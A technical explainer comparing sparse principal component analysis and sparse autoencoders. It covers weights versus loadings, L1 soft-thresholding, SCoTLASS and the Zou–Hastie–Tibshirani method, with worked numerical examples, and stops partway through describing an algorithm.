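# Sparse principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders: two kinds of sparsity and what each does for interpretability

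## Components, loadings and scores

Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) and sparse autoencoders both re-describe a large table of measurements in terms of new quantities, called components, that people hope to understand. Sparse PCA comes from statistics, where it grew in the early 2000s out of ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed independently in the 1930s. Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers now use mostly to interpret the internal activity of larger networks, especially language models. Both methods make many numbers exactly zero, but they put the zeros in different places, which accounts for much of the difference between them.

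Each method starts from a table with n rows and p columns. Each row is an example, and each column is an input dimension, which has a value for every example. In a survey, a row is a respondent and a column holds the answers to one question. In a gene-expression study, a row is a tissue sample and a column is the activity of one gene. Such tables can have far more columns than rows. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) mentions one with 59 rows and 21,225 columns. For a layer of a language model, a row is one token (a word or a piece of a word) that the model has processed, and a column is one neuron, meaning one entry in the list of numbers that the layer outputs for each token. Rows are easy to add in this case, since anyone with access to the model can run more text through it.

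### PCA as variance and as reconstruction

The analyst first subtracts each column's mean, so that every column averages zero. If the columns are in different units, the analyst usually also divides each by its standard deviation, because otherwise switching a column from inches to millimetres would change the components.

Now take p numbers w₁, …, w_p whose squares sum to 1, and use them to mix the columns into a single new one:

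t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p

PCA picks the mixture with the greatest variance. If S is the covariance matrix of the table, the variance of t is wᵀSw, and the vector w that maximises it is the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue (an eigenvector is a vector that S lengthens or shortens without turning it). The eigenvalue is the variance of t. The second component is the mixture with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, the third is the one with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with both, and so on.

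The same vectors also give the smallest total squared error when rebuilding the whole table from only q numbers per row with linear formulas. For a single direction, this follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the squared length of a row equals the squared length of its projection onto the direction plus the squared error. Each row's length is fixed by the data, so maximising the total squared length of the projections minimises the total squared error. More generally, for any q, the first q principal components give the best approximation of rank q, meaning the best one that any q columns of numbers can generate. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, computes it.

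How good the approximation is, people usually express as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared entries of the centred table)

In ordinary PCA this is also the variance of the retained components divided by the total variance of the columns. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and the second 16.7%, so two numbers per tooth retain over 95% of the variance in the nine measurements.

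### Weights and loadings

This procedure has two sets of coefficients. *Component weights*, the w's above, are used to compute a component's value from the input dimensions. *Component loadings* are used to reconstruct each input dimension from the components' values. A component's value on one example is its *score*. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder contains the weights, the decoder contains the loadings, and a score is called a "code" or "activation".

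In ordinary PCA the distinction between weights and loadings makes no practical difference, as an example with two variables shows. Let x₁ have variance 5 and x₂ variance 2, with a covariance of 2 between them. The first component weights them in the ratio 2 to 1, so, ignoring scale for now, let t = 2x₁ + x₂. The best loading for a variable is its regression coefficient on t, which is its covariance with t divided by the variance of t. The covariances are 2·5 + 2 = 12 for x₁ and 2·2 + 2 = 6 for x₂, and the variance of t is 30, so the loadings are 0.4 and 0.2. They have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the weights because the covariances form the vector Sw, which is proportional to w when w is an eigenvector of S. If the weights are rescaled to unit length, the loadings equal them, at 0.89 and 0.45. The component then has variance 6 out of a total of 7, so it explains 86% of the variance.

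Dropping x₂ from the mixture simplifies the component to t = x₁, with weights (1, 0). The loadings are then 5/5 = 1 and 2/5 = 0.4. A zero weight does not imply a zero loading, because x₂ still correlates with x₁ and t therefore still carries information about it. With these loadings, the component explains 83% of the variance. Reusing the weights as loadings would reconstruct x₂ as a column of zeros and explain only 71%.

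Sparse loadings do not guarantee sparse weights either. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, built a small table of three variables from two components, each with a loading of zero on one variable. A method that searches for sparse loadings, run from many random starting points, recovered the zeros exactly, but the weights that compute the two components contained no zeros.

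The difference between weights and loadings is easy to miss because much of the sparse PCA literature, including Jolliffe and Cadima, calls the entries of the eigenvector "loadings". This is misleading only when weights and loadings differ. Park and colleagues attribute some questionable practices in the field to this usage, such as testing methods that look for sparse weights on simulated data with sparse loadings. "Sparse loadings" is best read broadly, to mean that a component is tied to few input dimensions. Where the distinction matters, it is worth asking whether the weights, the loadings or both are sparse.

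### What people found hard to read

The fossil teeth components are easy to interpret because each has only nine coefficients, few enough to see the pattern at a glance. All nine coefficients of the first component have the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second contrasts the three lengths with the six heights and widths, so it represents an aspect of shape.

Components are harder to interpret with 13 variables. In *A Modified Principal Component Technique Based on the LASSO*, Jolliffe, Trendafilov and Uddin (2003) used a dataset that J. N. R. Jeffers published in 1967: 13 measurements on 180 pit props, the lengths of timber that hold up the roof of a mine. Six components explain 87% of the variance, but all 78 of their coefficients are nonzero. The second component has its largest coefficients on moisture content (0.55) and specific gravity (0.47), followed by knots per whorl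 (0.35), knot diameter (0.30) and the number of whorls (−0.25). The smallest is 0.002, for the number of annual rings at the top of the prop. It is unclear which of these coefficients a reader should ignore when interpreting the component. Jeffers skipped some of the middling values when he named the components.

People usually ignore the small coefficients, but Jolliffe and colleagues warn that this can mislead. The variables with the largest coefficients need not be the ones that best approximate the component, because a correlated variable may supply the same information as a discarded one. An older remedy, rotation, turns the six axes within the space they span until the coefficients lie either close to zero or far from it. The six components together still explain the same amount of variance, but they no longer come in order of importance. In the pit-prop data, the rotated component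 with the most variance is the fifth, and it is still complicated. Rotation also usually leaves the small coefficients nonzero.

Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006) point out in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis* that each principal component combines all p variables, typically with no zero coefficients, which often makes it difficult to interpret. They wanted to reduce the number of variables used as well as the number of dimensions. For example, the table of 59 samples and 21,225 genes has at most 58 components with any variance, but each has 21,225 coefficients.

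People turned to sparse autoencoders because the columns themselves were hard to interpret. A survey question, a gene or the diameter of a pit prop has a known meaning before any analysis begins, but a neuron does not. Researchers often find that a given neuron responds to an assortment of unrelated inputs, and such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which argues for sparse autoencoders as tools of discovery, describes the resulting puzzle. A decade of work had shown that the vectors inside language models are rich in information. For instance, a linear transformation of these vectors is enough to recover a word's part of speech. Yet inspecting the neurons one at a time did not reveal that information.

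A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions that are rarely active together. For example, a plane can hold three directions at 120 degrees to one another. If only one is active at a time, it can be identified because the projections onto the other two are negative. Each neuron is an axis of the plane and so takes part in several features.

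If the hypothesis is right, PCA is unsuitable because it can produce at most p components and its weight vectors must be orthogonal. A sparse autoencoder can be *overcomplete*, meaning that it has more components (also called latents) than input dimensions, provided that only a few of them are nonzero on any one example. Peng and colleagues explain the intuition that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. Early work on a one-layer language model reported latents whose meanings can be stated briefly, such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

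### How a penalty produces exact zeros

Both methods need a way to set numbers to exactly zero, and many versions of both use the *L1 penalty*. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the numbers' absolute values and is added to the quantity being minimised. Regression with an L1 penalty is called the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996.

One number shows how it works. Suppose the data on their own would set a coefficient to z. With the penalty, the best value is the b that minimises

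½(b − z)² + λ|b|

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Start at b = z, with z positive, and move b towards zero. Each small step saves the same amount of penalty, λ per unit. Each step also worsens the fit, at a rate equal to the distance already travelled. Moving pays until that distance reaches λ, so b stops at z − λ. If z is smaller than λ, though, b arrives at zero while the step is still worth taking, and there it stays, since going on into negative numbers would raise the penalty again. The rule for either sign is to bring z closer to zero by λ and to set it to zero if it is within λ already. Statisticians call this *soft-thresholding*.

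A squared penalty, ½λb², behaves differently because what it saves per step is λb, and that dwindles as b gets small. The minimum is at z/(1 + λ), which is zero only if z was. With λ = 0.5:

| z, the value without a penalty | with the L1 penalty | with the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.27 |

Raising λ to 100 would reduce the squared-penalty value for 0.3 to about 0.003, which is still not zero. As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks the large values it keeps, from 2.0 to 1.5 in the first row.

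Zou and colleagues prove that regressing a principal component's scores on all the variables with a squared penalty, then rescaling the coefficients to unit length, recovers the original PCA weights, whatever the size of the penalty. The squared penalty shortens the coefficient vector without changing its direction. Some of the coefficients become zero only when an L1 penalty is added.

Sparse PCA and sparse autoencoders can penalise different numbers. Zou and colleagues' version of sparse PCA penalises the weights, so that few input dimensions enter each component. The number of nonzero entries in a component's weight or loading vector is its *cardinality*. A sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty penalises the code, so that few components are active on each example. The average number active is the *L0* of the code. Neither property implies the other. A pit-prop component that used only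 the top diameter would have a cardinality of 1, but its score would be nonzero on practically all 180 rows, because every prop has a diameter. A latent that responds only to Arabic text may be inactive on nearly every token in an English corpus and still draw on every neuron in the layer. People have recommended each kind of sparsity as the way to make components interpretable.

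## Both methods written as one reconstruction problem

Sparse PCA and the sparse autoencoder both rebuild each row of the table from a handful of scores, and both minimise the squared error of the rebuilt row plus an L1 penalty. Write x for one row, p for the number of input dimensions and k for the number of components. Zou and colleagues put the weights in a p-by-k matrix B and the loadings in a matrix A of the same size. The scores are then Bᵀx and the rebuilt row is A Bᵀx. Their criterion is to minimise

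Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − A Bᵀxᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖² + Σⱼ λ₁ⱼ ‖βⱼ‖₁, subject to AᵀA = I

where βⱼ is the j-th column of B, ‖·‖² is a sum of squares and ‖·‖₁ a sum of absolute values. The condition AᵀA = I makes the columns of A *orthonormal*: each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others.

If B equals A and there are no penalties, this is ordinary PCA. As in the regression described earlier, the squared penalty alone changes only the lengths of B's columns. Their directions differ from those of A's columns only when the L1 penalty is added. (Zou and colleagues call the rescaled columns of B "loadings", but this report calls them weights.) In neural-network terms, the criterion describes a linear autoencoder (a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it) with an L1 penalty on the encoder.

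The basic sparse autoencoder, in the form that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, take as standard, minimises for each row

‖x − (D z + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = ReLU(E x + c)

and keeps every column of D at length 1. E contains the encoder weights, one row per latent. D contains the loadings, one column per latent. The vectors b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no code is ever negative.

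| | Sparse PCA | Basic sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Bᵀx | z = ReLU(E x + c) |
| Rebuilt row | A Bᵀx | D z + b |
| L1 penalty on | the weights, B | the codes, z |
| Constraint | orthonormal columns in A | unit-length columns in D |
| Number of components | at most p | any |

The autoencoder's penalty is on the activations rather than the parameters. B has kp entries regardless of the number of rows, so a zero in B applies to the whole dataset. The codes have k entries for every row, and the encoder determines which are zero separately for each example. Doubling the number of rows roughly doubles the total squared error but doesn't change the penalty on B, so λ₁ must also double to keep the same balance. The autoencoder's penalty grows in proportion to its error, so its λ can stay the same.

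scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, a chapter in the manual of a Python library, has a version in which the two problems are mirror images. It approximates the table X by a product UV, where U contains the scores and V the loadings. Sparse PCA adds an L1 penalty on V and limits the length of each component's column of scores in U. *Dictionary learning*, the older relative of the sparse autoencoder, adds the penalty on U and limits the length of each component's loadings in V. Turning the table on its side swaps U and V, so one problem on X is the other on Xᵀ. The library's faster variant of sparse PCA accordingly works through the table in batches of columns.

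The two objectives above mirror each other only approximately. The library's sparse PCA penalises loadings, while Zou and colleagues penalise weights. Dictionary learning has no encoder, and finds each example's codes by solving a separate lasso problem. A sparse autoencoder replaces these problems with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

### Why one side needs a fixed length

Fixing the lengths of the columns of A prevents sparse PCA from lowering its penalties just by rescaling the matrices. Without any constraint on A, dividing B by 10 and multiplying A by 10 would leave A Bᵀ, and so the error, unchanged, but would cut the L1 penalty to a tenth and the squared penalty to a hundredth. Repeating this would bring both penalties arbitrarily close to zero without setting any weight to zero.

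Rescaling can also shrink the autoencoder's penalty without changing its reconstruction. Dividing a row of E and its offset in c by 10 divides the corresponding code entry by 10, since ReLU(u/10) = ReLU(u)/10, and multiplying the matching column of D by 10 restores the reconstruction. Rescaling lowers the objective only when it lengthens the unpenalised vectors, so an upper limit on their length is enough, and scikit-learn imposes one.

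For a single component, the constraint does not worsen the fit. In the earlier two-variable example, the weights were (1, 0) and the loadings were (1, 0.4), which have length 1.08. Dividing the loadings by 1.08 and multiplying the weights by 1.08 gives loadings (0.93, 0.37) and weights (1.08, 0), with the same reconstruction. With several components, requiring the loadings to be perpendicular can worsen the fit.

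Penalising both sides also prevents the runaway, but the analyst then cannot control the sparsity of each side separately. In *Sparse Multivariate Factor Regression*, Kharratzadeh and Coates (2015) predict one table from another through a small number of components, with L1 penalties of strength λ₁ on the weights and λ₂ on the loadings. Let the absolute weights sum to a and the absolute loadings to b. Dividing the weights by s and multiplying the loadings by s gives a total penalty of λ₁a/s + λ₂bs, which the best s reduces to 2√(λ₁λ₂ab). This minimum depends on λ₁ and λ₂ only through their product, so the analyst cannot ask for very sparse weights and mildly sparse loadings.

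Kharratzadeh and Coates add a squared penalty on the weights to regain separate control. This gives a second control, but an indirect one. Raising λ₁ tenfold and lowering λ₂ tenfold is equivalent, after rescaling, to leaving both unchanged and dividing the squared penalty by 100. The ratio of the two L1 penalties therefore matters only because it changes the effective strength of the squared penalty.

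### How many components there is room for

A p-dimensional space can contain at most p mutually perpendicular directions, so an orthonormal A cannot have more than p columns. The columns of D only need unit length, so D can be overcomplete, with more than p columns. Wang and colleagues trained 90 sparse autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents, on three language models. They targeted an average of 50 to 820 active latents per token, or roughly 0.3% to 5% of the total.

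An overcomplete sparse PCA would not be worthwhile even without the perpendicularity requirement. However many components there are, A Bᵀ is still one p-by-p matrix applied to every row, and p components are enough to make it the identity. The simplest way is to make each component one of the original variables, with a single weight of 1. The error is then zero and the cardinality is as low as possible, but the analyst learns nothing. Sparse PCA is informative only when k is well below p, so that the components have to combine variables. In an autoencoder, the set of active latents changes from example to example, so the ReLU in effect applies a different matrix in different regions of the space. Extra latents can therefore reduce the error further or make the codes sparser.

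Sparse codes also have a degenerate extreme. If there is one latent per example, each column of D can point in the direction of one row of the table, and each code needs only one nonzero entry. A ReLU encoder can produce these codes whenever the rows are distinct and have the same norm, by setting each latent's threshold just below its response to its own row. At their extremes, then, sparse loadings return the columns of the table, while sparse codes return its rows. With language models, there are usually far more rows than latents, so sparse codes can't reach this extreme.

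### Where a score is zero

A linear score βᵀx is zero only when x lies on a particular hyperplane, and a row of continuous measurements practically never does. Setting more weights to zero changes the hyperplane's orientation, but the scores are still almost never zero. Data that are mostly zeros, such as counts of words in documents, are an exception. If the analyst does not subtract the column means, a component with nonzero weights on only three words has a score of zero for every document that contains none of them.

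ReLU(eᵀx + c), by contrast, is zero for every x on one side of a hyperplane. If eᵀx has a standard normal distribution, the latent is zero on half the examples when c = 0 and on about 98% when c = −2. The L1 penalty on z favors encoders whose latents are zero this often, though some designs keep a fixed number of the largest codes instead of using the penalty.

A sparse z does not imply zeros in E or D, because the objective does not penalize nonzero entries in either matrix. Rotating the axes of the input space, and E and D with them, can add or remove zeros in both matrices without changing any code.

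### When weights and loadings come apart

In the two-variable example, a variable with a weight of zero still had a loading of 0.4. Liu, Niang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables* that most sparse PCA methods make the weights sparse, which leaves the loadings dense, and that only a few make the loadings sparse.

If a variable's weight is zero, the component score can be computed without measuring that variable. *Revealing the Joint Mechanisms in Traditional Data Linked With Big Data* gives *polygenic risk scores*, which add up many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease, as a case for sparse weights, because the score should be based on a selection of variants. If a variable's loading is zero, the component contributes nothing to the reconstruction of that variable, which is closer to what people want when they ask which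 variables belong together. In *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021) compared six methods on simulated data and two real datasets, a personality questionnaire and gene-expression profiles from autism research. They recommend sparse loadings for exploring data and sparse weights for summarising it.

*A flexible framework for sparse simultaneous component based data integration* reports drawbacks of both sparse loadings and sparse weights in a version of PCA for several linked tables. With sparse loadings, a variable can have zero loadings on every component, which makes its column in the reconstruction all zeros. Sparse weights gave a better fit, but their sizes did not reflect how strongly each variable correlates with the component.

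Zeros in the weights are also less well determined. In the small table of Park and colleagues, the second variable equals 0.71 times the sum of the first and third. PCA's first component has weights (0.50, 0.71, 0.50). One run of Zou and colleagues' method, started from the PCA solution, found the weights (0, 1.41, 0), which produce the same score on every row. The first and third variables can have zero weights because they are redundant once the second is known, but they are still related to the component, which has a loading of 0.50 on each.

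Park and colleagues then simulated 1,800 tables from sparse weights, sparse loadings, or sparse singular vectors, which put zeros in both the weights and the loadings. Without noise, every method recovered the pattern of zeros perfectly for tables built from sparse loadings or singular vectors. Recovery was much poorer for tables built from sparse weights, even without noise, but the scores were still close to the true ones, with a median cosine similarity mostly above 0.9. Different sets of weights can evidently give nearly the same scores, so an interpretation that depends on exactly which weights are zero may be unreliable. Collecting more rows helps if the problem is having fewer rows than columns, but not if some columns duplicate others.

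Methods that extract one component at a time blur the distinction. Shen and Huang (2007), in *Sparse principal component analysis via regularized low rank matrix approximation*, approximate the table by t pᵀ, where t is a unit-length column of scores and p here stands for a vector of loadings with a penalty on it. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues class this as a sparse-loadings method. For a given p, however, the best t is proportional to Xp, so for the first component the same sparse vector is both weights and loadings. (Later components come from what is left of the table after subtracting the earlier ones, so the coincidence does not hold for them.)

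Sparse autoencoders have separate encoders and decoders from the start. A latent's row of E, together with c, determines which inputs activate it, while its column of D determines what it adds to the reconstruction. To steer a language model, Wang and colleagues add a multiple of a latent's column of D to the model's activations. This step doesn't use E, so someone who wants to predict its effect would look at D.

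### Zeros in more than one place

Nothing prevents a method from asking for zeros in both the loadings and the scores. Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie (2009), in *A penalized matrix decomposition*, find a vector u over the rows and a vector v over the columns that maximise uᵀXv, subject to

‖u‖² ≤ 1, ‖v‖² ≤ 1, ‖u‖₁ ≤ c₁ and ‖v‖₁ ≤ c₂

c₁ limits the L1 norm of u and c₂ limits that of v, so they control the two kinds of sparsity separately. Useful values lie between 1 and √n for c₁, where n is the number of rows, and between 1 and √p for c₂. With v fixed, the solution for u is Xv, soft-thresholded and rescaled to L2 norm 1. The positive half of a soft threshold is a ReLU with a negative offset, so the first component works much like a single latent whose encoder and decoder are the same sparse vector.

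Witten and colleagues illustrate double sparsity with simulated data on DNA copy number, the number of copies a tumour has of each stretch of a chromosome. The data have 12 rows, one per sample, and 1,000 columns, one per position. Five samples have extra copies from position 100 to position 500, so the component to find is a block of some rows and some columns. A variant that also penalises differences between neighbouring positions recovered both the samples and the region precisely. It outperformed the plain L1 version, which ignores the order of the columns.

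The limit on u restricts how many examples each component can be active on, but one example may still belong to every component. The autoencoder's penalty applies to all the codes together, so a latent may be active on most examples if the other latents' activations are low enough to compensate.

Two other factorisations that Witten and colleagues review also have zeros in both the scores and the loadings. Patrik Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding keeps all their values at zero or above and can apply an L1 penalty to either or both. Laura Lazzeroni and Art Owen's plaid model allows only the values 0 and 1 in both, so each component is a set of rows crossed with a set of columns. Such components are easy to describe, but no practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution.

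The right amount of sparsity on each side can be hard to determine from the data. Liu and colleagues applied a doubly sparse method to a table of 10 colours by 9 pieces of music, in which 22 people had matched a colour to each piece. One statistical criterion kept 6 colours and 2 pieces on the first component, and another kept 6 colours and 3 pieces. Ten repeats of cross-validation, which hides some entries and tests how well the model fills them in, gave settings from 0.33 to 0.75 on a scale that runs from about 0.33 to 1. Liu and colleagues suspect that the small size of the table is the cause. They also point out that double sparsity is not always desirable. For example, an analyst of documents may want each component to involve few words but keep every document.

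The weights and loadings can also both be sparse, as in Kharratzadeh and Coates's method when it is used to predict a table from itself. They give the example of share prices, where a component might represent an industry. Few companies belong to each industry, which makes the weights sparse, and one or two industries are enough to predict most companies' share prices, which makes the loadings sparse.

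The table below lists where each method imposes sparsity. Park and colleagues used USLPCA for their sparse-loadings results. This method, by Kohei Adachi and Nickolay Trendafilov, fixes the number of nonzero loadings in advance.

| Zeros in | What a zero means | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the score does not need this variable | Zou and colleagues |
| Loadings | the component adds nothing to this variable | Shen and Huang; USLPCA; sparse PCA in scikit-learn |
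| Codes | the component is inactive on this example | dictionary learning; the basic sparse autoencoder |
| Weights and loadings | the variable neither feeds the component nor draws on it | Kharratzadeh and Coates, with a table predicting itself |
| Loadings and codes | the component leaves out this variable or this example | Witten and colleagues; non-negative sparse coding; the plaid model |

### A worked example

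Take four input dimensions and two components with loadings (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. The loadings are orthonormal, so they can double as weights. Here are four examples that use both components:

| Example | Score on (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | Score on (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| (−3, −3, 1, 1) | −4.24 | 1.41 |

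Four of the eight loadings and four of the eight weights are zero, but none of the eight scores is. The first two columns of the data are identical, so the weights (1.41, 0, 0, 0) would give the same first score as (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) with one fewer variable. The L1 penalty is the same for both, because the absolute values add up to 1.41 either way. The squared penalty is lower for the equal pair, whose squares sum to 1 rather than 2. One effect of the squared term in Zou and colleagues' criterion is therefore that variables carrying the same information tend to enter a component together.

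Now let the loadings be (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, and let each example use only one of them. The encoder again has the same numbers as the decoder, with no offsets:

| Example | Code on (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | Code on (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

This time there are no zeros among the weights or the loadings, and four among the eight codes.

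The same four examples also have an exact description with sparse loadings. In all of them the first dimension equals the third and the second equals the fourth, so (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2 reproduce them just as well. The row (2, 2, 2, 2) then has scores of 2.83 and 2.83, and (2, −2, 2, −2) has 2.83 and −2.83. (A sparse autoencoder would need a third latent for the negative scores.)

| Description of the same four examples | Zeros in weights | Zeros in loadings | Zeros in codes | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of absolute codes |
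|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4.00 | 12.00 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.83 | 16.97 |

Both descriptions have zero error, so error can't distinguish them. A penalty on the weights favours the second (2.83, against 4 for the first), while a penalty on the codes favours the first (12, against 16.97 for the second). Ordinary PCA, after subtracting the column means, also gives the second, even though a single component generated each observation.

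The reverse exchange is not possible for the examples that use both components. Their four rows point in four different directions within a plane. Two components can line up with at most two of the rows, so at least six of the eight codes are nonzero. Using only one active component per example would require four components, one for each row.

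## Sparse PCA with a lasso penalty

Before anyone added an L1 penalty to PCA, analysts made components easier to read either by rotating them or by setting small coefficients to zero by hand. Researchers developed the lasso methods to address the faults of both approaches.

### Rotation and thresholding

Rotation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the columns of V are the weight vectors of the first k components, the rotated vectors are the columns of VR, where R is a k-by-k rotation matrix. The analyst chooses R to make the coefficients readable, usually with the varimax criterion. Varimax scores each component from zero, when all its coefficients have the same size, to one, when only one coefficient is nonzero.

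Varimax defines simplicity narrowly, as Jolliffe (2002) points out in his textbook on PCA. In a study of ten intelligence tests taken by 150 children on the Isle of Wight, the first component was close to a plain average of the ten scores. An average is easy to interpret, but varimax gives it the lowest possible rating. Rotation results can also change a good deal with the number of components rotated, as they did in this study between three and four. Principal components have perpendicular weight vectors and uncorrelated scores, but rotated components keep at most one of these properties. For sea temperatures in the Mediterranean, one rotated component had weights perpendicular to those of the other two, but its scores correlated with theirs at 0.21 and 0.35. Jolliffe advises rotating only components with similar variances, since there is then no dominant component to lose.

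In 1995 Jorge Cadima and Ian Jolliffe showed that thresholding, which sets small coefficients to zero, can reverse the meaning of a component. Their example, which Jolliffe repeats in the textbook, uses the yearly spending of groups of French families on seven foods. The second component has weights of 0.58 on bread, 0.41 on vegetables and 0.63 on milk, and the other four weights are at most 0.24 in size. Dropping those four leaves what looks like an average of spending on bread, vegetables and milk, which has a correlation of 0.77 with the full component. The best approximation from the same three foods has a correlation of 0.96, but its coefficients are 0.55, −0.27 and 0.73, so vegetables count against bread and milk.

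The sign changes because the foods are correlated. Write w_K for the weights of the variables the analyst keeps and w_D for those of the variables dropped. The coefficients that best approximate the component from the kept variables are

w_K + S_KK⁻¹ S_KD w_D

where S_KK is the covariance matrix of the kept variables and S_KD contains their covariances with the dropped ones. The second term is what the kept variables take over from the dropped ones. Thresholding omits it, which is correct only if the discarded part of the component is uncorrelated with every kept variable.

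Thresholding can also keep the wrong variables. Bread has the second-largest weight in the third component of the food data, yet the best three-food approximation to that component omits bread and has a correlation of 0.975 with it. Cadima and Jolliffe found that the correlations between the variables and the component are no more reliable than the weights for choosing which variables to keep. Trendafilov and Adachi, in *Sparse Versus Simple Structure Loadings*, object more generally that thresholding produces sparsity artificially.

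*Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2014) combines the two older practices into a sounder method. Ideally, it would find the rotation VR with the most zeros, but that problem is hard to solve. The algorithm instead rotates the PCA vectors, sets the small entries to zero, and then updates the rotation so that the sparse vectors match the PCA vectors as closely as possible. It repeats these steps until the result converges. The sparse vectors end up nearly perpendicular and span almost the same space as the PCA vectors.

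### SCoTLASS

Jolliffe and colleagues built simplicity into the maximisation itself. Their method, SCoTLASS (short for Simplified Component Technique-LASSO), finds the weight vector a that maximises the variance aᵀSa subject to

aᵀa = 1 and |a₁| + … + |a_p| ≤ t

with each later vector also perpendicular to the earlier ones. They wanted to replace the principal components rather than approximate them, so a SCoTLASS component may differ somewhat from any component of ordinary PCA.

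A limit t of √p or more has no effect, and the result is ordinary PCA. This is because the absolute values of the m nonzero entries in a vector of length 1 add up to at most √m, which they reach only when all m have the same size. At t = 1 each component consists of a single variable, and below 1 there is no solution. For t between 1 and √p, a component whose absolute weights add up to t must have at least t² nonzero weights. With t = 2, for example, it could have four weights of 0.5.

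The problem is not convex, so it can have several separate peaks, and an algorithm that only climbs may finish on a low one. Two variables are enough to produce separate peaks. Suppose both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and t = 1.2. PCA would choose the weights (0.71, 0.71), but their sum, 1.41, exceeds the limit. The best permitted weights are (0.97, 0.23) and (0.23, 0.97), each with a variance of 1.22. The point halfway between them, (0.6, 0.6), respects the limit on the sum but has a length of only 0.85 and a variance of 1.08, so the two solutions are separate peaks. With more variables there can be many peaks of different heights.

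The extra limit also rules out the fast matrix factorisation that solves PCA. Jolliffe and colleagues used a general-purpose gradient ascent method, which took an average of 11 seconds per run on a 1 GHz computer. With smaller values of t, the method was more likely to stop at a local maximum, so it needed more random starting points. The analyst also had to repeat the search for several values of t, because there was no rule for choosing one. Zou and colleagues considered the method infeasible for gene-expression data.

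Jolliffe and colleagues found in simulations that SCoTLASS recovers sparse structure when it exists but distorts the components when it does not. They simulated tables of six variables from known weights and measured the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors. In one table, the true weights of the first two components were large on three variables and close to zero on the other three. The SCoTLASS estimates with t = 1.75 were 9.4 and 10.0 degrees from the true vectors, compared with 12.9 and 12.0 for PCA and 37.7 and 45.2 for rotated PCA. In another table, all the true weights were of similar size. PCA was off by at most 6.4 degrees on both components, while SCoTLASS with t = 1.73 was off by 41. Each result comes from a single table, though Jolliffe and colleagues call these tables typical of their other simulations.

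### Sparse weights by regression

Zou and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by turning PCA into regression, for which fast lasso algorithms already existed. The scores of a principal component are Xv, where X is the centred table and v the weight vector. They are an exact linear combination of the variables, so regressing them on the variables ought to return v. With more columns than rows, however, infinitely many coefficient vectors reproduce the scores perfectly. A squared penalty of strength λ singles out one of them:

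β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX v

Since v is an eigenvector of XᵀX, with eigenvalue d², both matrices only change its length. The result is β = d²/(d² + λ) · v, and rescaling it to length 1 gives v again. This proves the earlier theorem that the squared penalty leaves the PCA weights intact.

The next step is to add an L1 penalty to this regression:

minimise ‖Xv − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖² + λ₁‖β‖₁

Statisticians call a regression with both penalties an *elastic net*. It is convex, and an algorithm that Zou and Hastie published in 2005 finds the solutions for every value of λ₁ with about as much computation as one ordinary regression. The analyst can therefore watch variables enter the component one after another and stop at a convenient point. The squared penalty is still useful here because a lasso on its own can select no more variables than there are rows, so with thousands of genes and a hundred samples it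 could select at most a hundred genes.

Unlike thresholding, this regression chooses the coefficients jointly, so a kept variable can take over the contribution of a dropped one. But it still approximates a component that PCA has fixed in advance. To let the component itself move, Zou and colleagues replaced v with a matrix A that the method also estimates, which leads to the criterion with A and B given in the previous section. The error in that criterion splits into two parts:

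‖X − XBAᵀ‖² = ‖XA⊥‖² + Σⱼ ‖Xαⱼ − Xβⱼ‖²

Here αⱼ and βⱼ are the j-th columns of A and B, and the columns of A⊥ are the directions perpendicular to all those in A. The first part does not involve B. The second is a sum of k separate regression errors, one for each component. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two matrices:

1. Start with the first k weight vectors of ordinary PCA as the columns of A.
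2. Hold A fixed. For each component, regress Xαⱼ on the variables with the elastic-net penalties. The coefficients are the new βⱼ.
3. Hold B fixed. Compute the singular value decomposition XᵀXB = UDVᵀ and set A = UVᵀ.
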